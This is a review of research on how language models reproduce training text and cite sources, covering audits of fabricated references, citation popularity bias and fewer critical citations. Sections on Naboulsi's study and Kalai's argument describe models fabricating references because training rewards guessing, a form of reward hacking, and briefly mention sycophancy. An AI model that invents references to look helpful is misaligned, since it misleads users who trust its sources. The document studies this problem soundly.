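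Small edits easily disrupt exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other files also contained, so the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on those longer than 15. Exact matching has the same weakness with prose, since a model that changes a word or two in every sentence leaves only short matches.

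### Why a match does not identify the origin

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of a model's output or as citations for it. One reason is that the same words often appear in several places. In a large sample of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 79% of 10-character strings occurred elsewhere in the sample, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings. Longer matches are better evidence of the source, but popular passages can have many copies.

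In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could finish when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences word for word.

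Some of these sequences had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping passages in the remaining data. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having memorised it. Only about 1% of the sequences survived a stricter filter that also removed partial matches. A long quotation is therefore good evidence that the training data contained something very similar, but weak evidence that the model learned it from the particular document a search tool finds.

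The result is even starker for code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared models that had extra training on a set of functions with reference models that did not. The reference models could also reproduce many of the functions almost exactly, either because they had seen similar code before or because the code was predictable. Only 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions could be reproduced by the trained model but not by the reference model.

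Matching also misses knowledge that a model states in its own words, so a search may find nothing even when the model learned the fact from a document in the collection.

### Quotation in recent models

Nobody seems to have published tests of the "according to" instruction or Quote-Tuning on the newest models, but related work suggests that models rarely reproduce long passages unless the text was common in training. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave OLMo 3 the beginnings of training documents, and the model continued with the exact next 50 tokens in 1.3% of attempts. For Comma, another open model, the rate was 0.9% when the sequence appeared once in the training data and 48.5% when it appeared at least ten times, although only 26 sequences were that common.

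Commercial models show a similar pattern when nobody asks them to quote. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Sol, write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Some of the real papers were from 2019 and were probably in the training data. Apart from the abstracts, the generated papers shared almost no runs of 13 words or tokens with the originals. The longest shared runs were mostly paper titles and standard reference-list entries, such as the full citation of a well-known 2016 paper.

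Developers can change how much text a model retains. *Memory Decoder at Scale* adds a trained memory component to a model and tests whether the model can fill in a hidden four-word phrase from its training data. The model with the memory succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 22.6% for a model given ordinary continued training on the same text. The test used specialised biological data, so the gain may differ for ordinary prose.

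Many developers don't want models to quote their training text, because a model that does so can also reproduce copyrighted or private material. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a method like theirs to extract sensitive text, and they recommend training models to quote only from trusted public sources such as Wikipedia. Researchers disagree about how serious the privacy risk is. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the danger of verbatim reproduction, especially for text that appears fewer than four times in the training data.

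*Apertus* (2025) tried to prevent such copying during the pretraining of two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It used Goldfish loss, which skips selected tokens when correcting the model's predictions and so makes long exact sequences harder to learn. To the training data, it added passages from Project Gutenberg books, some of them many times. Neither model reproduced these passages more than the baseline rate, however often they had appeared. A model trained this way may still have learned a book's content, but it would have little exact text to quote.

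## Audits of the references models produce from memory

Most models have had no special training in citing or quoting documents, but they will usually supply references when asked, including invented ones. Since 2023, researchers have audited these references by looking them up in library databases. The audits mainly test whether the cited work exists. Many also check details such as the authors and the year, and a few check whether the work supports the claim. None tests whether the model learned the claim from that work.

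### Three kinds of wrong reference

The most obvious error is to cite a work that doesn't exist. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models for titles on computer-science topics. One result was "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". No such paper turned up, but two real papers have similar titles, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control for Grid Computing" and "Access Control in Cloud ...".

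A model can also name a real work and get its details wrong. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a heart study but the identifier of an orthodontics paper in PubMed, a medical database.

Finally, a reference can describe a real work correctly, but the work doesn't support the claim. For example, Huang and colleagues' model cited a document about the far right in Canada for an answer about online communities. *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (Zuccon, 2023) found that ChatGPT's real references often didn't support its claims.

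Audits differ in how they separate fabricated references from real references with errors. If a model gives a real title but invents most of the authors, Topaz and colleagues count the paper as real and record an error in the author list. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) counts a real title paired with another real work's authors as fabricated, because no work has that title and those authors. Fabrication rates from different audits are therefore only roughly comparable.

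### The first audits

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained errors, according to *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*.

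Other early results were worse. Zuccon found that only 14% of ChatGPT's references existed, although about half of its answers were at least partly correct. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, tested whether two chatbots could reproduce the results of literature searches by human researchers. According to Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, only 16% to 20% of the DOIs in that study were right. (A DOI is a permanent code for a publication.)

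Fabrication rates depend on the task as much as on the model. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five titles on each of 200 specific computer-science topics and found that 46.8% were fabricated, compared with 18% in the literature reviews Walters and Wilder examined. A much larger audit, *GhostCite* (2026), covered 13 models, 40 fields and 375,440 references. Fabrication rates ranged from 14% to 95%.

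### Ten models and 69,557 references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared ten commercially available models, mostly the smaller ones from each developer. The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Each prompt asked for at least eight papers and told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed. One version asked for the most important papers on a topic (the "seminal" request), and the other asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025 (the "recent" request). Each model received each request three times.

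A program extracted 69,557 references and searched for them in three databases: CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It gave each reference a score out of 100 for its best match:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (0.6\,T + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y)$$

Here $T$ is the Jaccard index of the two titles (shared words divided by distinct words), $A$ is the overlap between the authors' surnames, and $Y$ is the agreement between the years. In the main results, Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80 and as fabricated otherwise. A second analysis lowered the threshold to 65.

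| Model | References | Fabricated, threshold of 80 | Fabricated, threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
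| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The threshold of 80 is too strict. Suppose the lighthouse register's full title is *Lighthouses of the Northern Coast: A Register of Lights and Keepers*, and a model leaves out the subtitle but gets the author and year right. The short title has 5 of the full title's 10 distinct words, so the reference scores 100 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 70 and counts as fabricated.

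Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references, 75 from each range of scores. All 75 with scores of at least 80 were real, as were 71 of the 75 with scores from 65 to 79 and 8 of the 75 with lower scores. About 17,000 references fell in the middle range. If the samples are representative, about 17% of the references across all ten models were fabricated, compared with 41.7% under the strict threshold. The samples are small, though, and the checker was a language model.

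A second problem probably makes the rates too low. Naser reports that models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for recent works and 55.0% when asked for seminal ones. These figures can't describe the same references as the table, because any average of the two must be at least 55.0%, but the overall rate is 41.7%.

The likely explanation is a third kind of prompt, which gave the model a list of papers and asked it to choose five. A model that copies a reference from a list isn't recalling it from memory. The paper doesn't state whether the totals include these references. Naser collected 15,150 responses, of which 3,030 were answers without references, leaving 12,120 with references. Ten models answering two requests on 101 topics three times each would produce only 6,060 responses from memory, so up to half of the responses with references may have come from the supplied lists.

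The table is therefore a poor guide to how often these models fabricate references from memory, but some comparisons are more reliable. All ten models did worse on recent requests, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Fabrication was lowest in AI, at 26.6%, and highest in structural engineering, at 50.1%. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5-mini fabricated far less than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than Haiku 3.5. Both differences have the same direction at either threshold.

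Naser also found that agreement between models could be used to filter titles. Titles given by only one model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for those given by three or more. Repeating the request to one model worked almost as well. Titles that came up at least twice in three attempts matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for titles that came up once.

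Invented titles vary from one attempt to the next, so the basic idea of checking for agreement is sound. The figures may be inflated, because models that choose from the same supplied list will agree on real papers. The filter also favours well-known works and discards real papers that only one model recalls.

### Does asking for references cause the fabrication?

The prompts in Naser's control condition told the models "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references," and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naser concluded that fabrication is a response to the prompt and not an intrinsic tendency of the models. But the result shows only that the models followed the instruction, not what they would have done with an ordinary question that let them choose whether to cite.

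Naboulsi's experiment comes closer to answering this. It used 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third had no correct reference. The experiment tested open models from three families at several stages of training. A base model has only been through pretraining, and post-training then uses example answers and ratings to turn it into an assistant.

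The simplest prompt contained only the question. Another also asked for at least two academic citations. A third asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, since a longer answer has more room for references. Naboulsi measured the share of answers with at least one fabricated reference. Answers with no references counted as free of fabrication, so these figures can't be compared with the per-reference rates in other audits.

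For the post-trained models, that share rose from 34% when the prompt contained only the question to 74% when it also asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer raised it to only 45%. For the original base models, it fell from 9% to 1% when the prompt asked for citations, but those models rarely gave references at all. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations.

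The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Naboulsi's original scoring method put the share at 57% instead of 74%, and the later correction relies on a language model that Naboulsi validated against labels from only one person. Part of the effect arises because the models gave more references when asked. Adjusting for this shrank the effect considerably but did not eliminate it.

So asking for references does increase fabrication. However, 68% of the answers contained a reference even when the prompt added no request for one, which suggests that models sometimes give references without an explicit request. Some of the questions themselves asked for published works, so the 68% figure doesn't show how often models volunteer references in ordinary conversation.

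### The strongest models without search

The best recent figures come from Topaz and colleagues, who tested 26 models without web search. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full, including an identifier. Any real paper counted, even if it wasn't the original. Across 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four databases.

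The strongest models did much better. This table shows three of them and the total for all 26:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those papers | Every detail right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

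Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, but Sonnet usually got the authors wrong. Across all models, the journal and year given for real papers were right more than 95% of the time. When the author list was wrong, the model typically named the first author correctly and invented the others. This may be because other papers often shorten a reference to the first author's name and "et al.", so that name appears more often in training data than the rest.

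Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and had a fabrication rate of 13.0%. A user who wants as many usable references as possible might prefer Sonnet, while one who can't check them might prefer a model that often declines.

The newest model in this test came out in May 2026, and nobody seems to have published comparable closed-book results for the stronger models released since. The study also didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages, so even a reference with every detail right could have been useless as evidence.

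A model that fabricates a smaller share of its references can still give users more fabricated ones if it gives more references overall. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families without internet access. The 2026 models gave far more references than the 2025 models, and the number of fabricated references per response rose in every comparison, even where the fabricated share did not.

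### What changes when models can search

Many people now use models that can search the web, so closed-book error rates don't describe the references they get. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three search-enabled models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) each paper's title and first author for 931 papers and asked for BibTeX entries, a standard reference format. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. Most errors were omissions, and only 1.8% of the fields contained invented information.

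The models got 92.7% of the fields right for popular papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. But new papers are also harder to find. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although it could not have memorised either group. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that drop to how well search engines had indexed the papers.

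In one small, nearly closed-book part of the study, GPT-5 answered 49 requests without searching and got 85.1% of the fields right. All but one of the requested papers were popular, and GPT-5 itself selected which requests to answer without searching, so it would probably do worse on a random sample of papers.

A dead web link may be one the model invented or one that used to work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and assumed that a page had never existed if the archive had no copy. Across ten systems, all with search, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% apparently never existed. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have been real.

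Two of the ten were research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Google's agent had the highest rate of apparently invented links, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's rate was 3.5%. When the researchers gave three other models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default public version of ChatGPT on orthopaedic guidelines. Of the 2,736 references ChatGPT gave, 195 (7.1%) were fabricated and fewer than half were entirely correct. It's unclear how many of the answers drew on a web search, so these figures shouldn't be compared with the closed-book rates.

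### Why models invent references

References follow a strict format, which a model can learn from millions of examples without remembering any particular paper. When its memory of a paper is incomplete, ordinary next-token prediction fills the gaps with likely words. Every part of the invented cloud-computing title, for example, is typical of the field. Naser's scores also fit this explanation, since only 6% of the references counted as fabricated had no detectable resemblance to an indexed work.

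Gaps in a model's knowledge are more common when its training data contains little about a subject. This would explain why models did worse on recent papers and on structural engineering. According to Naser, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reported that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% of those on less widely known disorders. Model size also matters. For every developer with models of different sizes in the test by Topaz and colleagues, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references.

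Thin memory doesn't explain why a model gives a reference instead of admitting that it has none. Naboulsi points to an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and tests reward guessing. Suppose a right reference earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong reference costs $c$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving a reference is

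$$p - c(1-p)$$

If there is no penalty for wrong references, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. With a four-point penalty, the model must be more than 80% likely to be right for guessing to help.

Naboulsi tested whether preference training, in which models learn to produce answers that raters prefer, might teach them to fabricate references. A program that scored references only on surface features, without checking whether they existed, gave the post-trained model's answer a higher score than the base model's 86% of the time. The score rose mainly with the number of references. Raters who don't check references could likewise favor answers that include more of them, even if they are fabricated.

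However, most of the rise in fabrication came before preference training. After instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, the odds of a fabricated reference were 10 times those of the base model. They rose to 17 times after preference training and stayed there after the final stage. Models may learn to give references whenever asked, whether or not they remember any. Naboulsi acknowledges that the study can't separate this from an effect of the reward, because it didn't change the reward during training.

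Training with search tools may also help explain why the newer models cite so much more. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that they learned to cite sources routinely while they had a search engine, then kept doing so without one, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Can a model tell which references it invented?

Agrawal and colleagues tested two ways of checking a reference by questioning the model that produced it. In the direct method, they asked whether the paper exists, using three wordings ten times each, and recorded how often the model said yes. In the indirect method, they asked who wrote the paper in three separate conversations, then had the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped.

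The researchers use the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" as an illustration. A model may confirm every time that the paper exists, but when asked who wrote it, the model names Ran Gelles and two others in one conversation, Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another, and four different people in a third. The lists don't overlap, which suggests that the model has no stored information about such a paper.

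The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real reference scores higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the indirect question scored 0.878 and the best direct question scored 0.887. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two worked best for every model. Neither kind was effective for the smaller Llama models.

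Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman all three times it was asked. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the similar title was enough to produce their names. Direct questions tended to fail on plausible titles, such as the title of a survey on a subject that has none.

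Agrawal and colleagues argue that models often have enough information to recognise their fabricated references, so better methods of generating text might prevent some of them. Their checks require many extra questions for each reference, while looking up the title in a database takes less computation and is more accurate. The experiment is more useful as evidence about what models retain than as a way to check references.

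Models sometimes identify fabrications without such a procedure. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) reports that GPT-4 acknowledged that 84.3% of its fictional references were fictional, compared with 12.2% for GPT-3.5. Claude Opus 4.8's frequent refusals seem to be a more cautious version of this behaviour, but about a fifth of the references it did give were still fabricated.

Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to separate real from fabricated references using the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter model as it processed them. On references from questions it wasn't trained on, the classifier had an AUC of 0.886. A measure of question difficulty did little better than chance, so the classifier wasn't just detecting hard questions. Another classifier, trained to tell true statements from false ones in general, had an AUC of only 0.434 on the references, so the signal that distinguishes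 fabricated references in this model is different from the one that distinguishes ordinary false statements.

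## Which sources models recall: popularity and citation bias

The real works that models name from memory are mostly well known. In Naser's audit of ten models, the median citation count of the real references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,133 for GPT-5-nano. Naser puts the median for papers in the same fields at 50 to 100. The usual explanation is that a famous paper's title and authors appear many times in the training text, so a model is trained more often to predict them. The evidence for this is fairly good but indirect, because these studies count citations rather than appearances in training data.

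### Recall rises with citation count

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers in each of 20 areas of computer science and checked all 100 records by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no known paper. The median citation count was 818, although the prompt asked for recent papers, not influential ones.

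For the real papers, Niimi used a small language model to score how close each record was in meaning to the true record. A score of 1 means a near-perfect match, but even a record with invented co-authors, journal, volume and page numbers scored 0.798.

The scores rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The fitted line is

$$\text{similarity} = 0.129 + 0.088 \ln(\text{citations})$$

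The logarithm is the natural one, since Niimi equates a value of 4.51 with about 90 citations. For a paper with 100 citations, the logarithm is 4.61, so the line predicts 0.129 + 0.088 × 4.61 = 0.53. Other values follow in the same way:

| Citations | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 |

Every tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.20, so going from 10 citations to 100 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The line is based on 81 records, and Niimi does not explain why two of the 83 real papers are missing.

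Niimi also reports two thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores. The second, at 1,248 citations, is where scores begin to cluster near 1, judged by eye from the plot. Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces records above this point almost word for word.

The change around both numbers is gradual. The fitted curve climbs from 20% to 80% of its range as citations increase from about 6 to about 1,300. Four errors that Niimi prints as examples also involve papers with between 2,613 and 19,612 citations, well above the second threshold. In one, GPT-4.1 gave the right title, "Self-Supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive", but listed five people who did not write the paper.

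Another comparison in the paper makes the effect of popularity look larger than it is. Niimi gave each record 2 points if it was right, 1 if it was partly right and 0 if it was invented, then split the 100 records at the median citation count. The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. Those averages are only possible if at least 14 of the 17 invented records were in the less-cited half, where an invented paper with no citations would fall. If all 17 were there, the real papers alone would average 1.24 in the more-cited half and 1.09 in the less-cited half.

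The study covers one model, one field and 100 records, and the citation counts date from October 2025, more than a year after GPT-4.1's training data ends. The upward trend is probably real, but the numbers may not hold for other models.

### Titles before page numbers

Niimi then looked at which details were right in the 68 partly correct records. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations increased, starting from fairly low counts. Journal names and complete co-author lists were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers.

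Repetition may explain why models recall a paper's title and first author better than its volume and page numbers. Blog posts and lecture notes often mention the title and first author, but volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. Topaz and colleagues found a similar pattern for authors in biomedicine.

The result for publication years is harder to believe. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi infers that the model guesses a year from the topic instead of remembering it. However, the prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four of the printed errors, GPT-4.1 gave 2023 as the year for a paper that came out between 2020 and 2022, so it may have been following the prompt. In the biomedical audit by Topaz and colleagues, models rarely got the year of a real paper wrong.

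Leaving out the 15 perfect records also distorts this analysis. Every remaining record has at least one error, so if a famous paper's title and authors are right, the mistake has to be in the year, the journal or the numbers.

Repetition doesn't help much when several famous works resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative Adversarial Nets" in 2014 and "Generative Adversarial Networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 credited them with a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi compares this, only as an analogy, to older models of associative memory, in which similar stored patterns can merge into one that matches neither.

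### Using a model's memory to measure impact

If models remember prominent papers better, how well they remember a paper might indicate its prominence. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) propose measuring research impact this way. They gave 17 open models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024, then compared the scores with citation counts from May 2026.

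The rank correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both measures put the papers in the same order. The model with the strongest correlation, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, answered 32.3% of questions correctly for papers with no citations and 41.9% for papers with at least 500.

The correlation was 0.19 for papers from 2024 and 0.06 for those from 2023. Shen and colleagues emphasise this because the 2024 papers had almost no citations when the models were trained, so the models can't have learned which ones were highly cited. They argue that some papers attract discussion early, which puts them into the training text and later brings them citations. That is plausible, but the sample has only 134 papers from 2024, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

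The title question, as printed, gives away its answer by including the title it asks the model to identify. Questions about authors were the best at separating highly cited papers from the rest, perhaps because well-known authors are discussed and cited more. A score based on these author questions would partly measure how well known a paper's authors are.

A correlation of 0.15 is far too weak to judge individual papers by. It is also much weaker than Niimi's 0.75, possibly because half of the papers in this sample had 24 citations or fewer. At 24 citations, Niimi's fitted line predicts a similarity of only 0.41, so there may have been little memorization to measure.

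### Comparisons with researchers' own choices

Researchers also cite famous papers, so high citation counts among a model's references don't alone show that the model is more biased than people. A fairer test compares the model's references with the ones researchers chose for the same text.

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, hid the references in papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended and asked the model to suggest replacements. The suggested papers that really existed tended to be more recent than the original references and to have more citations, fewer authors and shorter titles. According to PromptLayer's *Do Large Language Models Inherit Our Citation Biases?* (2024), a summary of the study, the popularity bias remained after controls for publication year, title length and venue.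 Algaba and colleagues found that the suggestions still fitted well into the network of citations around each paper.

A follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), moved beyond recent papers to articles published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. It gave the model each article's title, authors, venue, year and abstract, and asked for as many references as the article had. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Citing Less Critically*, both studies found that models broadly follow human citation patterns but favour highly cited work and small teams more than people do.

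In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues compared reference lists for 10,000 papers, about 275,000 references in total, including lists that GPT-4o wrote from memory. They concluded that the citation links within the generated lists look human, but the content of the cited titles and abstracts is biased.

Naser's figures support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. One of the two main requests was for the "most important and influential" papers, which amounts to requesting popular work. Some references may also have come from lists that Naser supplied. Naser gives no source for the field medians.

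Naser found that between 77% and 92% of each model's real references were free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature in general. Developers can more easily include free papers in training data, which could explain the difference. But free papers also tend to attract more citations, and Naser did not compare them with equally cited papers behind paywalls, so citation counts could explain it too.

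The references from the two GPT-5 models had the highest median citation counts, the largest shares of open-access papers and the lowest fabrication rates. These models also gave only about half as many references as most of the others. A model that lists only the best-known works will invent fewer references but leave out more of the literature.

### Fewer critical citations

Liu, Chen and colleagues also studied what researchers and models use citations for. They collected 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2025 and removed one citing sentence at a time, 63,944 in all. They gave a model the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works cited. The model then wrote a replacement sentence and named the works it would cite.

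A separate model labelled each sentence by its purpose. Supporting citations back up the paper's claims or approach, contrasting ones present a competing method or a conflicting result, and mentioning ones give background. In one gap, the original paper cited work showing that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 instead cited a paper as evidence that models can have this ability.

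Across the full collection, 19.3% of the researchers' citing sentences were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the models'. GPT-5.1's share was about 14%. Five of the six models also wrote more supporting sentences than the researchers did. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models' replacements were contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time.

To test whether search would help, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web access on a subset of 599 gaps:

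| Who wrote the sentence | Supporting | Contrasting | Mentioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 33.2% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 39.9% | 10.9% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with web search | 44.4% | 10.2% | 45.4% |

The researchers' shares are nearly equal because the team chose about 200 gaps of each kind, so the subset exaggerates how often researchers criticise earlier work. The last two rows still show that search made almost no difference to the share of contrasting citations, which suggests that the problem isn't a lack of access to critical papers.

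Some of the shortfall may come from the task, because the original authors knew which work they wanted to criticise, while the model had to guess from the surrounding text. Giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract barely changed the result, but even these may not reveal a disagreement expressed only in the missing sentence. However, guessing doesn't readily explain why most models wrote so many more supporting sentences.

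The model's labels seem good enough to show the direction of the effect. Three people labelled both versions of 77 sentences without seeing the model's labels. By majority vote, they labelled 26% of the originals and 18% of GPT-5.1's replacements as contrasting, and 37% of the originals and 55% of the replacements as supporting.

The purpose of a citation also affected how popular the cited paper was. In supporting sentences, DeepSeek V3.2 cited papers with about 4.5 times as many citations as those the researchers cited for the same purpose, and GPT-5.1 cited papers with about 3.6 times as many. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, where two models cited less popular papers than the researchers did. Age bias, however, was strongest in contrasting sentences, where the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the researchers'. Part of that age gap is unavoidable, because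 the models' training had ended before any of the 2025 papers appeared. The abstract gives the impression that popularity bias is also strongest for contrasting citations, but the results don't show this.

Liu and colleagues also report that researchers cited themselves or a direct co-author 7% to 10% of the time, while models cited the researcher or a direct co-author at most 1.6% of the time. They suggest that this could expose readers to work from outside an author's network. But the prompts did not include the authors' names, so the models had no direct way to tell which papers were by an author or a co-author. The result is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it could see a user's name and previous papers.

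### Why well-known works dominate

Part of the popularity bias comes from counting only references that exist. Suppose a model tries to cite 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, and gets 90% of the famous ones right but 10% of the obscure ones. The real references are then 45 famous papers and 5 obscure ones, so famous papers make up 90% of the list even though the model tried to cite both kinds equally often.

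Liu and colleagues could not match 29.5% of GPT-5.1's citations to a database record, so they left those citations out of their analysis of popularity. In a sample of 100 unmatched titles, 51 were garbled versions of real works. If Niimi is right that models make more errors on less-cited papers, the analysis dropped obscure works more often than famous ones.

The team repeated the analysis using only gaps where the researchers and all six models had at least one matched citation. In supporting sentences, the papers cited by DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 still had 4.7 and 3.7 times as many citations as the researchers' choices. The difference therefore isn't just a result of the models succeeding in different places, but the failed attempts are still missing from the data. Those attempts would help determine whether models prefer famous papers or just remember them better. The distinction hardly matters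 to a user, since the usable references are mostly to popular works either way.

Repetition in the training data is the best-supported explanation for why models recall some sources better than others. Niimi cites Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models answer questions more accurately when the pretraining data contains more relevant documents. The open model Comma also completed passages far more often if they appeared at least ten times in its actual training data. Galactica's bias towards popular papers shrank as the models grew, which is consistent with this explanation because larger models can retain text that appears less often.

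Citation count is only a proxy for repetition in the training data. Highly cited papers also tend to be older, easier to access and on more popular subjects, and any of these could affect recall.

A model would show some popularity bias even if it remembered every paper equally well, because its training text cites famous papers more. This alone explains why a model would match researchers' bias, but not why it would exceed it. The way a model chooses its output could account for the rest. Suppose researchers making a certain claim cite paper A 50% of the time, paper B 30% and paper C 20%. A model that has learned these proportions exactly, but always gives the most probable reference, will cite A every time. Liu and colleagues ran all six models with a setting that always picks the most probable next token, which could have contributed to the extra bias they found. Drawing many random samples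 for each missing citation would show how much it contributed.

The role of tuning is less clear. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5 models to cite only when they are confident, which would favour well-known works. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lack of criticism may be related to sycophancy, models' tendency to be too agreeable. Neither study compared a model before and after tuning. Tuning can also hide what a model remembers. Two of the Qwen models that Shen and colleagues tested declined to answer more than 97% of the questions, so their low scores may reflect caution more than poor memory.

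Researchers could separate these explanations using the OLMo models, whose complete training data is searchable. They could count how often each paper's title, first author and full reference appear in the data, then test an OLMo model on a fixed list of papers, including obscure ones, and keep every failed attempt in the results. If the model remembered some papers better than others with the same number of citations, researchers could use the counts to check whether repetition explained the difference. Separate counts for journals and page numbers would test Niimi's account of why models learn those details last. The strongest test would be to train a new model on text with extra copies of randomly chosen references, because the added repetition would be unrelated to a paper's fame.

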